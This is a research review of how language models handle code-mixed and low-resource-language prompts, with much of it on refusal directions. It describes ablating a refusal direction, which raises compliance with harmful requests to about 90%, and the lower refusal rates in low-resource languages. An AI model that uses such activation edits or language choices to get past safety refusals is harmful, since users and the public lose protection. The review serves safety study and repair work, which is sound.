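The researchers tested 49 mixed questions on Aya-Expanse-8B in both native script and Latin letters. Romanising the Hindi moved questions with Hindi grammar further from English, with the anchor bias going from −1.02 to −3.03. For questions with English grammar, it rose from +0.07 to +0.71. This is limited evidence from one small model, but it doesn't support the idea that a shared alphabet makes a model treat romanised Hindi as English.

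### What anchor bias says about wrong answers

Answer scores fell by 3.5 points from the English version when the mixed question used English grammar. Park and colleagues report a fall of 6.2 points when it used the other language's grammar, although the fall calculated from their listed scores for the ten models is 6.0. Across combinations of model and type of mixing, anchor bias had a correlation of 0.485 with the change in score, so questions that stayed closer to English tended to lose fewer points.

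This is modest evidence that the internal shift causes the errors. On average, the versions with English grammar have both a higher anchor bias and a smaller fall, so part of the correlation comes from that difference in averages. The estimate is also imprecise. A separate calculation over 16 combinations gave a correlation of 0.524, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.81.

Scores can also fall with hardly any shift. When a language model switched words in the questions at random, the anchor bias was nearly zero, at −0.026, yet scores fell by 5.2 points. Questions with more natural switches and no set grammar shifted more, with an anchor bias of −0.103, but their scores fell slightly less, by 4.4 points.

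The size of the grammar effect on answers is also uncertain. Winata and colleagues tested more languages and a partly different set of models, and found average scores of 14.9 with English grammar and 14.4 with the other language's grammar. Llama-3.3-70B did better with the other language's grammar in their test, but better with English grammar in Park and colleagues' test.

Native speakers in the study by Winata and colleagues judged the versions with non-English grammar more natural. The questions that a model represents furthest from English are therefore closer to how bilingual people write.

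Seven of the ten models scored higher on questions that combined the other language's grammar with some English words than on questions entirely in the other language. Three commercial models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, also did best in English and worst in the other language, with mixed questions in between. A simple explanation is that models retrieve facts best through English and lose some of that advantage as questions become less English.

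### Moving the question back towards English

To test whether the position matters, Park and colleagues changed it. Their steering method, CANVAS, averages the activations of the English tokens in a mixed question at each of the last 30% of layers. It then moves every token of the other language part of the way towards that average:

$$h' = (1 - \alpha)\,h + \alpha\,c$$

Here $h$ is the token's activation, $c$ is the English average and $\alpha$ sets how far $h$ moves toward $c$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, $h$ moves halfway. The method sets $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.75 for each question, with larger values for questions that lean further from English.

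With steering, the average score rose in all 13 models tested, from 8.8 to 9.6 overall, and the gain was statistically significant in 11 of them. For example, a question with Korean grammar asked Llama-3.1-8B what year a fire damaged the Süleymaniye mosque. The model answered 2019 without steering and 1660, the correct year, with it. But steering also changed the model's answer to a Spanish-framed question from 2018, which was correct, to 2017.

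The correlation alone could not show whether late-layer activations affect the answers at all. Steering shows that they do, and that moving them towards English helps slightly on average. It doesn't show that the shift away from English was what caused the errors. The controls in Qwen3-30B-A3B make that reading harder to defend:

| Intervention | Mean answer score |
|---|---|
| None | 6.81 |
| Random direction of the same size | 8.18 |
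| English average from an unrelated question | 8.65 |
| English average from the same question | 8.75 |

An average taken from an unrelated question gives about 95% of the gain, so steering hardly depends on the English words in the question. Even a random direction gives about 70%, but in the study's main comparison a random direction left the same model almost unchanged (6.93 against 6.91), so it is unclear how much the direction matters.

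Like the wrong-sentence activations in Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments, CANVAS may give the model a general push towards English instead of restoring lost meaning. The benefit doesn't come only from matching the language of the answer, because steering towards English still raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores by 0.4 to 0.5 points when it had to answer in Korean or Spanish.

CANVAS is close to activation patching on mixed input, but it blends an average into many tokens across many layers, so it can't show at which layer a mixed question's meaning becomes available. The neurons that Trinley and colleagues linked to mixed text in Aya-23 were mostly in the last five of 32 layers, which fits the late shift that Park and colleagues found.

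*Qwen-Scope* (2026) also points to the late layers, though it concerns language mixing in a model's output. In five models, a feature for Chinese grew stronger over the tokens before an unintended switch to Chinese. Subtracting the feature's direction at the final layer made these switches less common.

### A truthfulness probe tested on Hinglish

A probe can sometimes detect a signal despite a shift in position. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested this with a probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct. The study trained the probe on answers to questions in English or Hindi alone, then applied it unchanged to Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English.

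The questions asked for a fact from a short passage. A program made the Hinglish versions from 2,242 Hindi passages and questions by replacing up to about 40% of the content words with English ones from a dictionary. It kept the Hindi grammar and function words. The study read activations from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer.

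Probes trained on English reached an AUC of 0.876 to 0.939 on Hinglish, and those trained on Hindi reached 0.939 to 0.991. The English-trained probes averaged only about 0.03 below probes trained on Hinglish. They scored at least 0.876 even at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A direction learned from one language can evidently rank mixed-language cases well.

The models' accuracy was a different matter:

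| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

Mixing English words into the Hindi did not reduce accuracy, which was already very low in Hindi. The English and Hindi questions only partly overlapped, so the difference between the languages can't be measured exactly from the table. A high AUC is compatible with poor answers, because the probe only has to rank the few correct answers above the many wrong ones.

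There are reasons to discount the highest AUCs. Mistral answered only 17 of the 2,242 Hindi questions correctly, so any estimate for it is unstable. The Hindi-trained probes also had an advantage because every Hinglish test item came from a Hindi item in their training data.

The scoring is also a problem. Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, and notes that this can reject correct answers with different wording. If a model often gave correct answers in English when the reference was in Hindi, the accuracy figures would be too low, and a probe could do well partly by detecting the language of the reply.

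The result is encouraging for harm probes, but it doesn't carry over directly, because whether an answer matches a passage is a different property from whether a request is harmful. Word-by-word substitution also leaves out the irregular spelling and language switching of real Hinglish.

### Training on mixed text

Anchor bias also cannot distinguish a mixed question that is equally close to both single-language versions from one that is equally far from both, because it is a difference and equals zero in each case. In *Neither Here Nor There*, Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026) found something like the second case in encoder models, which turn text into representations but do not write replies. Each of their 21,139 examples was a romanised Hinglish sentence with its English and Hindi versions. They gave a model a sentence in one form and checked whether its match in another form was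 the most similar of 11 candidates.

The standard encoders matched English and Hindi sentences to each other better than they matched either to Hinglish. mBERT, an early multilingual encoder, matched English sentences to their Hindi counterparts 72.3% of the time but to their Hinglish counterparts only 55.7% of the time. Further training on Hinglish brought English and Hinglish closer together but weakened the match between English and Hindi.

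It is hard to tell from a finished large model whether mixed text created its shared representations or only sharpened them. Small models trained from scratch allow a cleaner comparison. For *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026), Rooryck, Cai and colleagues trained models of about 98 million parameters on 100 million words of English, Dutch and Chinese. Some models saw only single-language documents. Others saw the same material after a language model had translated some words in one third of it and about half the sentences in another third.

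The researchers then tested whether a sentence's closest match among 997 candidates in another language was its translation. Between English and Chinese, it was 61.4% of the time for models trained first on mixed text and then on single-language text, compared with 5.5% for models trained without mixed text. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Matching improved during the mixed stages, and the improvement lasted through the final single-language stage.

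Mixed text also helped words that had never appeared inside a sentence in the other language. The correct translation rose 4.5 percentile points in the similarity ranking for these words, compared with 6.4 for words that had appeared in such sentences. For languages with different scripts, then, mixed text came close to creating the shared representation. English and Dutch words were already closely aligned without mixing, so there was much less left to improve.

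The alignment appeared only when the mixing made sense. It did not appear in a control that Rooryck and colleagues call "word salad", where they inserted randomly chosen foreign words.

Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026), in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, got a different result for Chinese. They trained similar small models on text in which a program had swapped about 10% of the words using an automatically built dictionary. The rate of finding an English sentence's Dutch translation rose from 13.9% to between 17.2% and 30.5%, depending on the method, but the rate for Chinese translations fell from 5.6% to less than 3%. The models also did worse on Chinese grammar.

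The quality of the mixing probably contributed to the disagreement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionary and grammar tools were error-prone, and these errors could matter more for distantly related languages. The measurements also differed, since Huang and colleagues averaged token embeddings (the numbers a model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them), while Rooryck and colleagues averaged activations from the upper half of the layers.

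In Huang and colleagues' English–Chinese models, words became more similar to their translations, but also to unrelated words in the other language, so the right translation was no easier to pick out.

Training on mixed-language text may help larger models too, though probably only partly. *Lost in the Mix* (2025) found that fine-tuning on mixed text recovered part of the performance that models lost on mixed-language versions of standard tests. But models can also develop shared representations without such training. The larger models that Wu and colleagues studied already had similar activations for translations, without any training designed to mix languages.

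## One refusal direction tested in many languages

The mixed-language experiments described so far used harmless questions, so they could not test refusal. Wang and colleagues did test it, but each of their prompts was in a single language. They built a refusal direction from prompts in one language, then removed or added it while a model answered requests in other languages. If models had a separate refusal mechanism for each language, removing the direction built from German prompts should not affect refusals in Chinese.

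### How the direction is built

The prompts come from a collection called PolyRefuse, which starts with English requests that Arditi and colleagues had used. The harmful requests come from three safety benchmarks, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to translate them into 13 more languages, including German, Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. To check the translations, they translated the harmful prompts back into English and scored how close the meaning was to the original. Yoruba had the lowest score, 72 out of 100, and Dutch had the highest, 91.

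The researchers then measured how strongly each model leaned towards refusing each harmful prompt. Refusals tend to open with the same few tokens, such as "I" in English, "Ich" in German and 我 in Chinese. The refusal score compares the probability that a reply opens with one of these tokens, the set $R$, with the probability that it opens with anything else:

$$\text{refusal score} = \log \sum_{t \in R} p_t \;-\; \log \sum_{t \notin R} p_t$$

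If the refusal tokens have a combined probability of 80%, the score is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The score is zero at 50% and negative below that. Wang and colleagues dropped every harmful prompt with a negative score, so the direction comes only from prompts the model tended to refuse.

They drew 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in each language from those that remained. They computed the difference of means at every layer and at each formatting token after the request to get candidate directions. They ablated each candidate and ruled out any whose removal changed the probabilities of the reply's first token by more than a set amount, because such a change suggests general damage to the model. From the rest, they kept the one whose removal lowered the refusal score most on a separate set of prompts.

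### Removing it and adding it

The main tests gave 572 harmful requests per language to models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Replies were translated into English where necessary, and a classifier called WildGuard then labeled each one as a refusal or as compliance. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

Ablating the English direction raised compliance substantially in every language and every model. The researchers then repeated the test on three models with directions from German, Chinese and Thai. Ablating each one raised compliance to around 90% or more in all the other safety-aligned languages, where the models normally refuse harmful requests. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well.

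Adding a direction from English, German or Thai had the opposite effect, bringing compliance close to zero in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, in which all three models normally answered more than half of the harmful requests. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 lowered its compliance in Yoruba from 58% to 28%.

Could removing almost any direction disrupt refusal? Wang and colleagues checked this in English on Llama-3.1-8B, by ablating two of the candidates that they had not selected. They also measured the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

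| Direction removed | Refusal rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 68.5 |
| Selected direction | 2% | 68.0 |
| Another candidate, from layer 12 | 100% | 65.8 |
| Another candidate, from layer 3 | 55% | 66.0 |

Only the selected direction removed nearly all refusals, and it did the least damage to general knowledge. This control covers one model and one language, but the result makes it unlikely that the ablated models comply simply because ablation damaged them.

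A response counts as compliance here if the model did not refuse, even if it gave no harmful help. In one Korean example, Gemma 2 accepted the request after ablation but wrote something supportive instead. Wang and colleagues say such cases are a fairly small share of the total.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports a similar effect in two Llama models from which other developers had ablated the refusal direction. On average across 12 European languages, 59% of the ablated 8-billion-parameter model's answers were harmful, compared with 10% for the ordinary version. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 68% and 3%. In both ablated models, the averages for the six high-resource languages and the six lower-resource ones were within two percentage points of each other. The language used to build the direction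 is unknown, so this result shows that one edit affects refusal in all 12 languages, but not that a direction from one language transfers to another.

Krasnodębska and colleagues then trained the ablated models to refuse again. With English examples alone, the average share of harmful answers across languages fell to 2.5% in the smaller model and 5.1% in the larger one. In the larger model, the share was still 9% in the lower-resource languages, compared with 1% in the high-resource ones.

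*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal directions also transfer between English and Chinese in models that write by filling in masked tokens, so transfer does not depend on a model writing from left to right.

### What the transfer shows

These results are causal evidence, unlike a probe's accuracy. If removing a direction learned from German prompts stops refusals in Chinese, the Chinese refusals must have depended on something along that direction.

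As with the averaged activations for "book", the result doesn't show whether the languages share an English representation or a language-neutral one. If the middle layers turned every request into English, the Chinese and Thai directions would transfer just as well.

This result also doesn't show that models recognise harm equally well in every language. Wang and colleagues say their analysis covers what happens after a model identifies harm. A model could have one refusal mechanism for all languages and still fail to trigger it in some.

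Adding a refusal direction gives weaker evidence than removing (ablating) it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that, with English prompts, adding the direction for any category of refusal had much the same effect, but ablation revealed clearer differences between the directions. Ablating a direction built from safety refusals largely stopped refusals of that kind, but the models still refused about 30–50% of requests in other categories, such as incomplete questions. So although adding an English direction causes refusals in Thai, this doesn't prove that models normally use that direction when refusing in Thai.

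Adding a direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Wang and colleagues report the effect of addition only on harmful requests, but Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tested harmless ones too. Faruna's method uses an English direction to raise each activation's harm score to at least a fixed minimum. This made models refuse more harmful requests in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa. But if the minimum is above all the original scores, harmful and harmless requests end up with the same score. Llama-3-8B refused nearly all the harmless requests. At the strongest setting for Qwen2.5-7B in Hausa, refusals of harmful requests rose by 51 percentage points, but the model also refused half of the harmless ones.

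Faruna read a sample of these replies and found that most of the apparent refusals from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models instead expressed uncertainty about the language. Most of those from Llama-3.1-70B were real refusals, but Faruna didn't measure how often that model refused harmless requests.

The method usually lowered the refusal rate in Arabic, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results. Before any steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 11% of Faruna's harmful Arabic requests but most of those used by Wang and colleagues. The conflict may therefore come from differences in the prompts or in how each study detected refusals.

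### Parallel directions, overlapping groups

Wang and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for how models can refuse less reliably in some languages even if the refusal mechanism is shared. They compared each language's refusal direction with the differences of means in the other languages and found high cosine similarity, especially around the layers where the directions worked best. The directions are therefore roughly parallel, but harmful and harmless prompts are less clearly separated outside English.

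A simple drawing shows how both can be true. Imagine a sheet of paper on which each dot is a prompt. A dot's height shows how far its activation reaches along the refusal direction, and its position from left to right shows its language. English dots are on the left and those of a second language are on the right. In every group, the dots spread up to 3 units above and below the centre:

| Group of prompts | Centre | Range |
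|---|---|---|
| English, harmless | 0 | −3 to 3 |
| English, harmful | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Second language, harmless | 1 | −2 to 4 |
| Second language, harmful | 5 | 2 to 8 |

In each language, an arrow from the centre of the harmless group to the centre of the harmful group points straight up. The cosine between the two arrows is therefore 1, even though the English arrow is 10 units long and the other only 4. The English groups have a wide gap between them, while the groups in the second language overlap between 2 and 4. If the model refuses everything above 6, it refuses all the harmful English requests but only the highest of those in the second language.

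In the drawing, ablation moves every dot to height 0, so the model refuses nothing in either language. Adding 5 units moves the second language's harmful group to between 7 and 13, so the model refuses all of those requests. But the harmless group moves to between 3 and 9, so the model refuses some harmless requests too.

Wang and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means compact groups that are far apart, and a score near 0 means overlap. The table compares English with German, Thai, Yoruba and Chinese:

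| Model | English | Other four languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22–0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.20–0.29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.23–0.29 |

But separation alone doesn't predict refusal. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba scored higher on separation than the other three non-English languages, although both models seldom refused harmful requests in Yoruba. In the drawing, this would happen if the harmful and harmless groups were compact and both below 6. The groups would be easy to tell apart, but the model would refuse nothing. Aziz and colleagues, who extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, found that prompts in low-resource languages often reach less far along the shared direction, so researchers must add more of it to cause refusal.

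In Wang and colleagues' plots, the harmful requests that a model answered lay between the ones it refused and the harmless ones. For each of six languages, the researchers took the difference between the mean activations of the answered and refused harmful requests. When they subtracted this difference from the activations of answered requests, the models refused at least 75% of them. When they added it to the activations of refused requests, the models answered at least 20%, and in one case all of them. Part of the difference between the two kinds of request is therefore a shift in activations that researchers can reverse.

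### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba is the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, and transfer worked least well in it. Yoruba could be a special case, or transfer could be weaker in low-resource languages generally. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik.

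The model usually refused harmful requests in Belarusian, but answered about nine in ten in Bashkir and Tajik. This creates a ceiling effect, because a compliance rate that starts near 90% can hardly rise, however well the ablation works. Ivanova therefore divided each increase in compliance by the largest increase possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

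Here $c$ is the compliance rate before or after ablation. When Ivanova removed the English direction, compliance in Bashkir rose from 0.879 to 0.977. That is an increase of only 0.098, but the most it could have risen was 0.121, so $\Delta$ is 0.81. A value of 1 means that the ablation removed all remaining refusals, 0 means that it had no effect, and a negative value means that refusals increased. Ivanova's compliance rates give these values:

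| Source of the direction | Effect in English | In Belarusian | In Bashkir | In Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction worked in all four languages, and the Belarusian one worked well in most. The Bashkir direction did little in English and increased refusals in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions transfer to varying degrees, and that those from languages in which the model seldom refuses don't reliably affect refusal in any language.

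The table doesn't fully support the last part of that conclusion. Removing the Tajik direction eliminated 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English, and neither language was close to its ceiling. A direction extracted from a language with very few refusals can evidently still capture part of the shared refusal mechanism.

The values in the Bashkir and Tajik columns are also less certain than the others because the model initially refused few of the 572 test prompts in those languages, about 69 in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik. The 0.13 for the Belarusian direction in Bashkir corresponds to a rise in compliance of less than two percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

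Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 0.24 to 0.01 in Belarusian, from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. Ivanova describes the effect in Bashkir and Tajik as partial, since the model still answered more than 40% of the harmful requests. But compliance fell about twice as much in those languages as in Belarusian, where it could fall by at most 0.24.

The angles between the directions only partly match these effects. At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction, the Belarusian direction closely aligned with it. The Bashkir and Tajik directions were nearly at right angles to it, with a cosine of about −0.01 for Bashkir, yet removing the Tajik direction clearly affected English. The Bashkir and Tajik signals aligned better with English at other layers, around 35–40 for Bashkir and 20–25 for Tajik. Comparing languages at a single layer can therefore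 miss similarity at other layers.

This may help explain why Oppong and colleagues reached such a different conclusion from Wang and colleagues. They compared the English harm direction with those for Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in four models. Their main results cover three of these at layer 16. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, the cosine for literal translations was between −0.15 and 0.15. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 0.46. They take these results as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in these languages.

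Their evidence counts against the idea that harm directions are parallel in every language. But a direction can affect refusal in another language even when the cosine between the two languages' directions is low, as the Tajik direction shows. In Qwen2.5, the cosine between the English and Hausa directions was only 0.03, yet Faruna made Qwen2.5-7B refuse in Hausa by adding an English direction. Adding that direction pushes the model towards refusal whether or not the model's own signal for harm in Hausa points the same way.

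### Building a direction where a model seldom refuses

A poor direction from Bashkir could mean that the model has no usable refusal mechanism for Bashkir, or that the method can't find it from so few refusals. The procedure keeps only harmful prompts that the model leans towards refusing. If a model refuses 10% of 300 harmful prompts, only about 30 remain, and the random error in their average is roughly twice as large as with the intended 128. These 30 may also not represent the rest. The last step picks the direction that reduces refusal most, which is harder to identify when there is little refusal to reduce.

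Keeping all the harmful prompts wouldn't solve the problem. If the model doesn't represent most of them as harmful, the difference of means will mainly reflect topic and phrasing.

Wang and colleagues' Yoruba results suggest that a refusal direction transfers better when the model refuses more requests in the source language. The Yoruba direction transferred poorly overall, but it did better in Gemma 2, which refused more Yoruba requests than the other two models. The source prompts were the same for all three models, although the models differ in other ways. The researchers identified the English "I" as the opening token for Llama's refusals of Yoruba requests, which suggests that many of those refusals were in English.

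The best evidence for a shared mechanism is that the English direction removed 81% of the remaining refusals in Bashkir and 89% in Tajik. When the model did refuse in these languages, it mostly seems to have relied on the same mechanism as in English. This fits a narrower version of the universality claim, that a model refuses in much the same way in every language where it refuses at all. But the narrower claim still rests on one model for Bashkir and Tajik, and on machine translations that Ivanova checked using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native fluency in any of the three languages.

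### From whole languages to mixed prompts

Every prompt in these experiments was entirely in one language. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) collected mixed-language prompts for *Minionese*, but their geometric analysis used fully translated prompts. In that analysis, only the first of five refusal directions carried over to other languages. The claim that the refusal direction works the same way on mixed-language prompts is therefore an inference.

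If refusals in Hindi and English both depend on one direction, refusals of requests that mix the two languages probably do too, so ablating that direction would probably suppress them as well. It is much harder to predict how high a harmful mixed-language request will score along the direction. Its score could fall between those of its English and Hindi versions, or below both if the model misinterprets the mixture. Testing this would require scoring matched harmful and harmless requests in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two along the same direction.

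## Harmful requests that are recognised but not refused

To refuse a harmful request, a model must at least register the harm and then produce a refusal. Zhao and colleagues found traces of the first step at the last token of the request and of the second in the formatting tokens that follow it. The whole request is available to the model at both positions, so both could carry the same information. But when the researchers left out the formatting tokens, models refused far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that the refusal forms at those tokens.

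The researchers compared a model's activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last formatting token. At each position, the harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster and the harmless requests that it answered formed another. The researchers then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model had answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless cluster. At the last formatting token, each kind of mistake was closer to the other cluster. The activations are therefore grouped by harm at the first position and by the model's decision at the second.

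### A test that separates harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues built a harm direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals doesn't distinguish them.

The researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different words. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm should then produce "Certainly", which sounds like agreement, while a push towards the words of a refusal should produce "No".

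| Request | No steering | With the harm direction | With the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The row for harmful requests is the most informative, because adding the refusal direction makes the model deny that a harmful request could cause harm. A direction that represented the judgement of harm would do the opposite.

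A reader of the researchers' post about the work objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. They think the direction encodes a signal for producing typical refusal words, and they consider it an open question whether models have any deeper concept of declining. The objection does not affect the result for the harm direction, because that direction changed the model's answer about harm.

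Zhao and colleagues also found that training models to accept harmful instructions hardly changed the models' internal harm signal. All of this work was in English, so it shows that models can recognise harm without refusing, but not that a change of language causes this.

### Refusals across 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues looked for the same split in three models and 23 languages, with every prompt wholly in one language. They extended PolyRefuse, the translated collection used to test refusal directions, to ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests. The refusal rates were:

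| Requests and model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Harmful, Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Harmful, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Harmful, average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| Harmless, average | 1.1% | 1.7% | 9.8% |

GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, classified each reply as a refusal or not. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 92.5% of 600 replies in low-resource languages. In 32 of the 45 mismatches, it labelled the reply a refusal and the reviewers did not, so the true refusal rates in those languages are probably somewhat lower than the reported ones.

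The researchers built one harm direction from all ten high-resource languages to test whether the models represented requests as harmful even when they failed to refuse them. They read this direction at the layer where ablating it reduced refusals most. In the middle layers, ablation cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models.

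In low-resource languages, the same direction still ranked most harmful prompts above harmless ones. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the weakest. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUC and few refusals. But harmful prompts had lower harm scores on average than they did in high-resource languages.

### How separation can survive while refusal fails

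Suppose a model refuses any request with a harm score above 2. In each group of prompts, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8. The AUC and the refusal rate then depend on different distances:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad \text{refusal rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - \tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ are the mean scores of harmful and harmless prompts, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $\tau$ is the refusal threshold, and $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The AUC depends on the gap between the two means, and the refusal rate depends on how far $\mu_H$ is above $\tau$.

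| Invented case | Harmful mean | Harmless mean | AUC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 0 | 0.996 | 89% |
| Second language, both groups lower | 1.5 | −1 | 0.986 | 27% |
| Second language, only the harmful group lower | 1.5 | 0 | 0.908 | 27% |

Refusals of harmful requests fall from 89% to 27% in both versions of the second language, although the AUC stays above 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 brings them back to 89% in each version. The model then refuses only 3% of harmless requests when both groups have shifted, but 27% when only the harmful group has. A high AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that lowering the threshold will restore refusals of harmful requests without also causing many refusals of harmless ones.

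Real models have no single explicit cutoff, but the example suggests a testable prediction. If low scores cause the missing refusals, raising the scores should bring refusals back. Aziz and colleagues found that adding the harm direction restored refusals in many low-resource settings.

These scores may not measure recognition alone. Aziz and colleagues read them at the final token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations track whether the model refuses. The choice of layer doesn't clearly separate harm from refusal either. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found distinct harm and refusal directions in five model families, but in Llama-3.1-8B the two are close in the middle layers and diverge only in the late ones. Aziz and colleagues read that model at layer 10 of 32. A low score may therefore partly reflect that the model is not about to refuse. Even so, a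 weak refusal signal that is consistently stronger for harmful prompts means that the model distinguishes them in some way.

### Recalibrating the signal

Aziz and colleagues then built a fix that leaves the model's weights unchanged. It classifies a prompt using the model's activations, then steers the model according to the result.

To build the classifier, the researchers compute a harm direction in each of the ten high-resource languages. These directions span a ten-dimensional space, so ten numbers describe a prompt's position in it. A logistic regression trained on high-resource examples converts those numbers into one score, $g(x)$. The researchers can add 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language to the training data. They choose the threshold $\tau$ that best separates the harmful training examples from the harmless ones.

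While the model writes its reply, the method changes the activation $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \lambda v & \text{if } g(x) > \tau \\ h - (h \cdot v)\,v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the shared harm direction scaled to length 1. The method adds it to prompts that the classifier labels harmful and ablates it from the rest. The strength $\lambda$ is the upper quartile of harmful scores in high-resource languages minus the lower quartile of harmless scores. With the invented English scores, $\lambda$ would be about 4.1. A harmful prompt that scores 1.5 in the second language would move to 5.6, above the refusal threshold of 2.

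The researchers measured selectivity, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points. The averages for the six low-resource languages were:

| Model | No repair | High-resource data only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

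With the target-language examples, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2% across the three models, and refusals of harmless ones rose from about 10% to 12.7%. Scores on a multilingual version of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, changed by at most 1.2 points. Average selectivity was 54.5 for this method, compared with 33.6 and 6.8 for two earlier steering methods given the same data. The one that scored 6.8 made models refuse more than half of harmless requests.

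With high-resource data alone, the threshold was badly placed for Llama, and the repair made the model's refusals less selective. The method ablates the harm direction whenever the classifier classifies a prompt as harmless, so any harmful prompt it misses loses whatever harm signal it had. With a few dozen examples in the target language, the repair made refusals more selective instead.

In a simpler version with only the shared direction, one or two target-language examples of each kind were often enough to improve the classifier noticeably. Building a new direction from the same few examples usually worked worse, as did calibrating a threshold on a random direction. The examples mostly serve to set the classifier's threshold on a scale that the model already has.

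### What the repair could not fix

After the repair, models still answered about a third of harmful requests in low-resource languages. Some of these failures came from the classifier and others from the steering:

| Model | Refused | Not refused: classifier missed the harm | Not refused: direction added without effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 12.0% | 25.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.8% | 8.6% | 0.6% |
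| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 25.9% | 26.2% |

Gemma fits the threshold account well. When the classifier recognised a harmful prompt, adding the direction nearly always led to a refusal. Most of Qwen's failures, however, came after a correct classification. In one low-resource language, the classifier caught 84% of harmful prompts, yet Qwen failed to refuse more than half of all harmful prompts after the method added the direction.

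A better threshold would not fix those cases. The strength may have been wrong for the language, or later layers may not have turned the signal into a refusal. Some replies may also have been garbled or irrelevant text, which the judge was instructed to count as non-refusal. Native speakers working with Oppong and colleagues saw Qwen2.5 produce corrupted script in Amharic, one of the six low-resource languages. Ivanova found a similar result for Bashkir and Tajik, where adding the English refusal direction restored only some of the missing refusals.

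PolyRefuse is machine-translated, so Aziz and colleagues also tried the repair on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests that native speakers wrote or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Refusals rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama. The classifier missed only about 5% of the requests. Adding the direction to every request raised Llama's rate only to 62%, so most of Llama's remaining failures to refuse arise after classification.

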